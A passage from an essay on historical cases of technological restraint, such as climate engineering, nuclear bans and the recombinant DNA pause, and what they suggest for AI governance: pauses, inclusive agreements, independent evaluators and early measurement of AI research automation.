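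There is some evidence that people forgo valuable technologies, at least for a while. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected a large gain but held back because of harm to others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, describes three. Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Safety rules made American nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build. Covid vaccines could probably have been ready more than a month sooner if researchers had tested them by deliberately infecting volunteers.

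The main doubt about applying the climate engineering case to AI is that a cooler planet helps everybody, so no company could keep most of the value, whereas AI companies expect to keep a great deal of theirs. The norm against climate engineering was also fragile. After the editor of one major journal broke the taboo on discussing it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. It is easy to mistake an impossible technology for one that people chose not to pursue. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a plausible case that nobody has investigated, but if Smalley was right that molecular assemblers are impossible, their absence is not evidence of restraint.

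Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews a longer list of bans and finds that they tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and have mostly kept to the ban. Human cloning stayed banned in most countries largely because hardly anyone wanted it. No ban was fully effective. AI meets only the condition about equipment, and may not meet it for long.

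None of this refutes the conjecture, because it has no deadline. Fifty years without climate engineering doesn't rule out somebody doing it later. But a long delay can still help if people use it to develop protection first. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, which could have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. Cryptographers are trying to put protection first by replacing current encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that could break it.

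### The inferences that survive

The best investment is usually a defence that people can adopt without anyone else's permission. New encryption met that condition, but Szilard's secrecy didn't because it needed other scientists to agree. For AI, this favours protecting models from theft and repairing the software they might attack. Nobody has found a comparable defence against a superintelligence or a mirror bacterium, so such defences can't be the whole plan.

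A pause is more likely to hold if it is short, covers specific work and gives people a question to answer before they resume. This is a modest inference, since it rests mainly on the recombinant DNA pause. By contrast, the industry and many of the signers ignored the 2023 AI letter, according to Vermeer. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models is closer to what the biologists did.

An agreement has to include everyone who can act alone, preferably before they have much to lose. Berg managed this with Cohen and Boyer, but Szilard failed with Joliot-Curie. The scientists who warned about mirror life began warning before any company depended on making it. It is too late to do that for AI in general, and an agreement among American companies would still leave out the Chinese ones.

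It also matters who controls a trigger. Nauru could start the seabed countdown regardless of what scientists knew, and AI companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Outside evaluators with real access would help, as long as the company can't dismiss them.

When a dispute depends on something measurable, people should measure it early. The physicists of 1942 knew they lacked data on nitrogen but didn't get it until the 1950s. Chemists never settled how many reactions an assembler could control. In AI, the equivalent is how much of a company's research its models can already do without people. Evaluators inside the laboratories are only beginning to track this.

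The cases don't support the hope that companies or governments will forgo something enormously valuable for decades just because of a warning. The nearest example may be the many countries that gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. According to Sandberg, efforts to stop the spread of those weapons have relied more on political pressure than on law. But much of that pressure came from countries that kept their own nuclear weapons.
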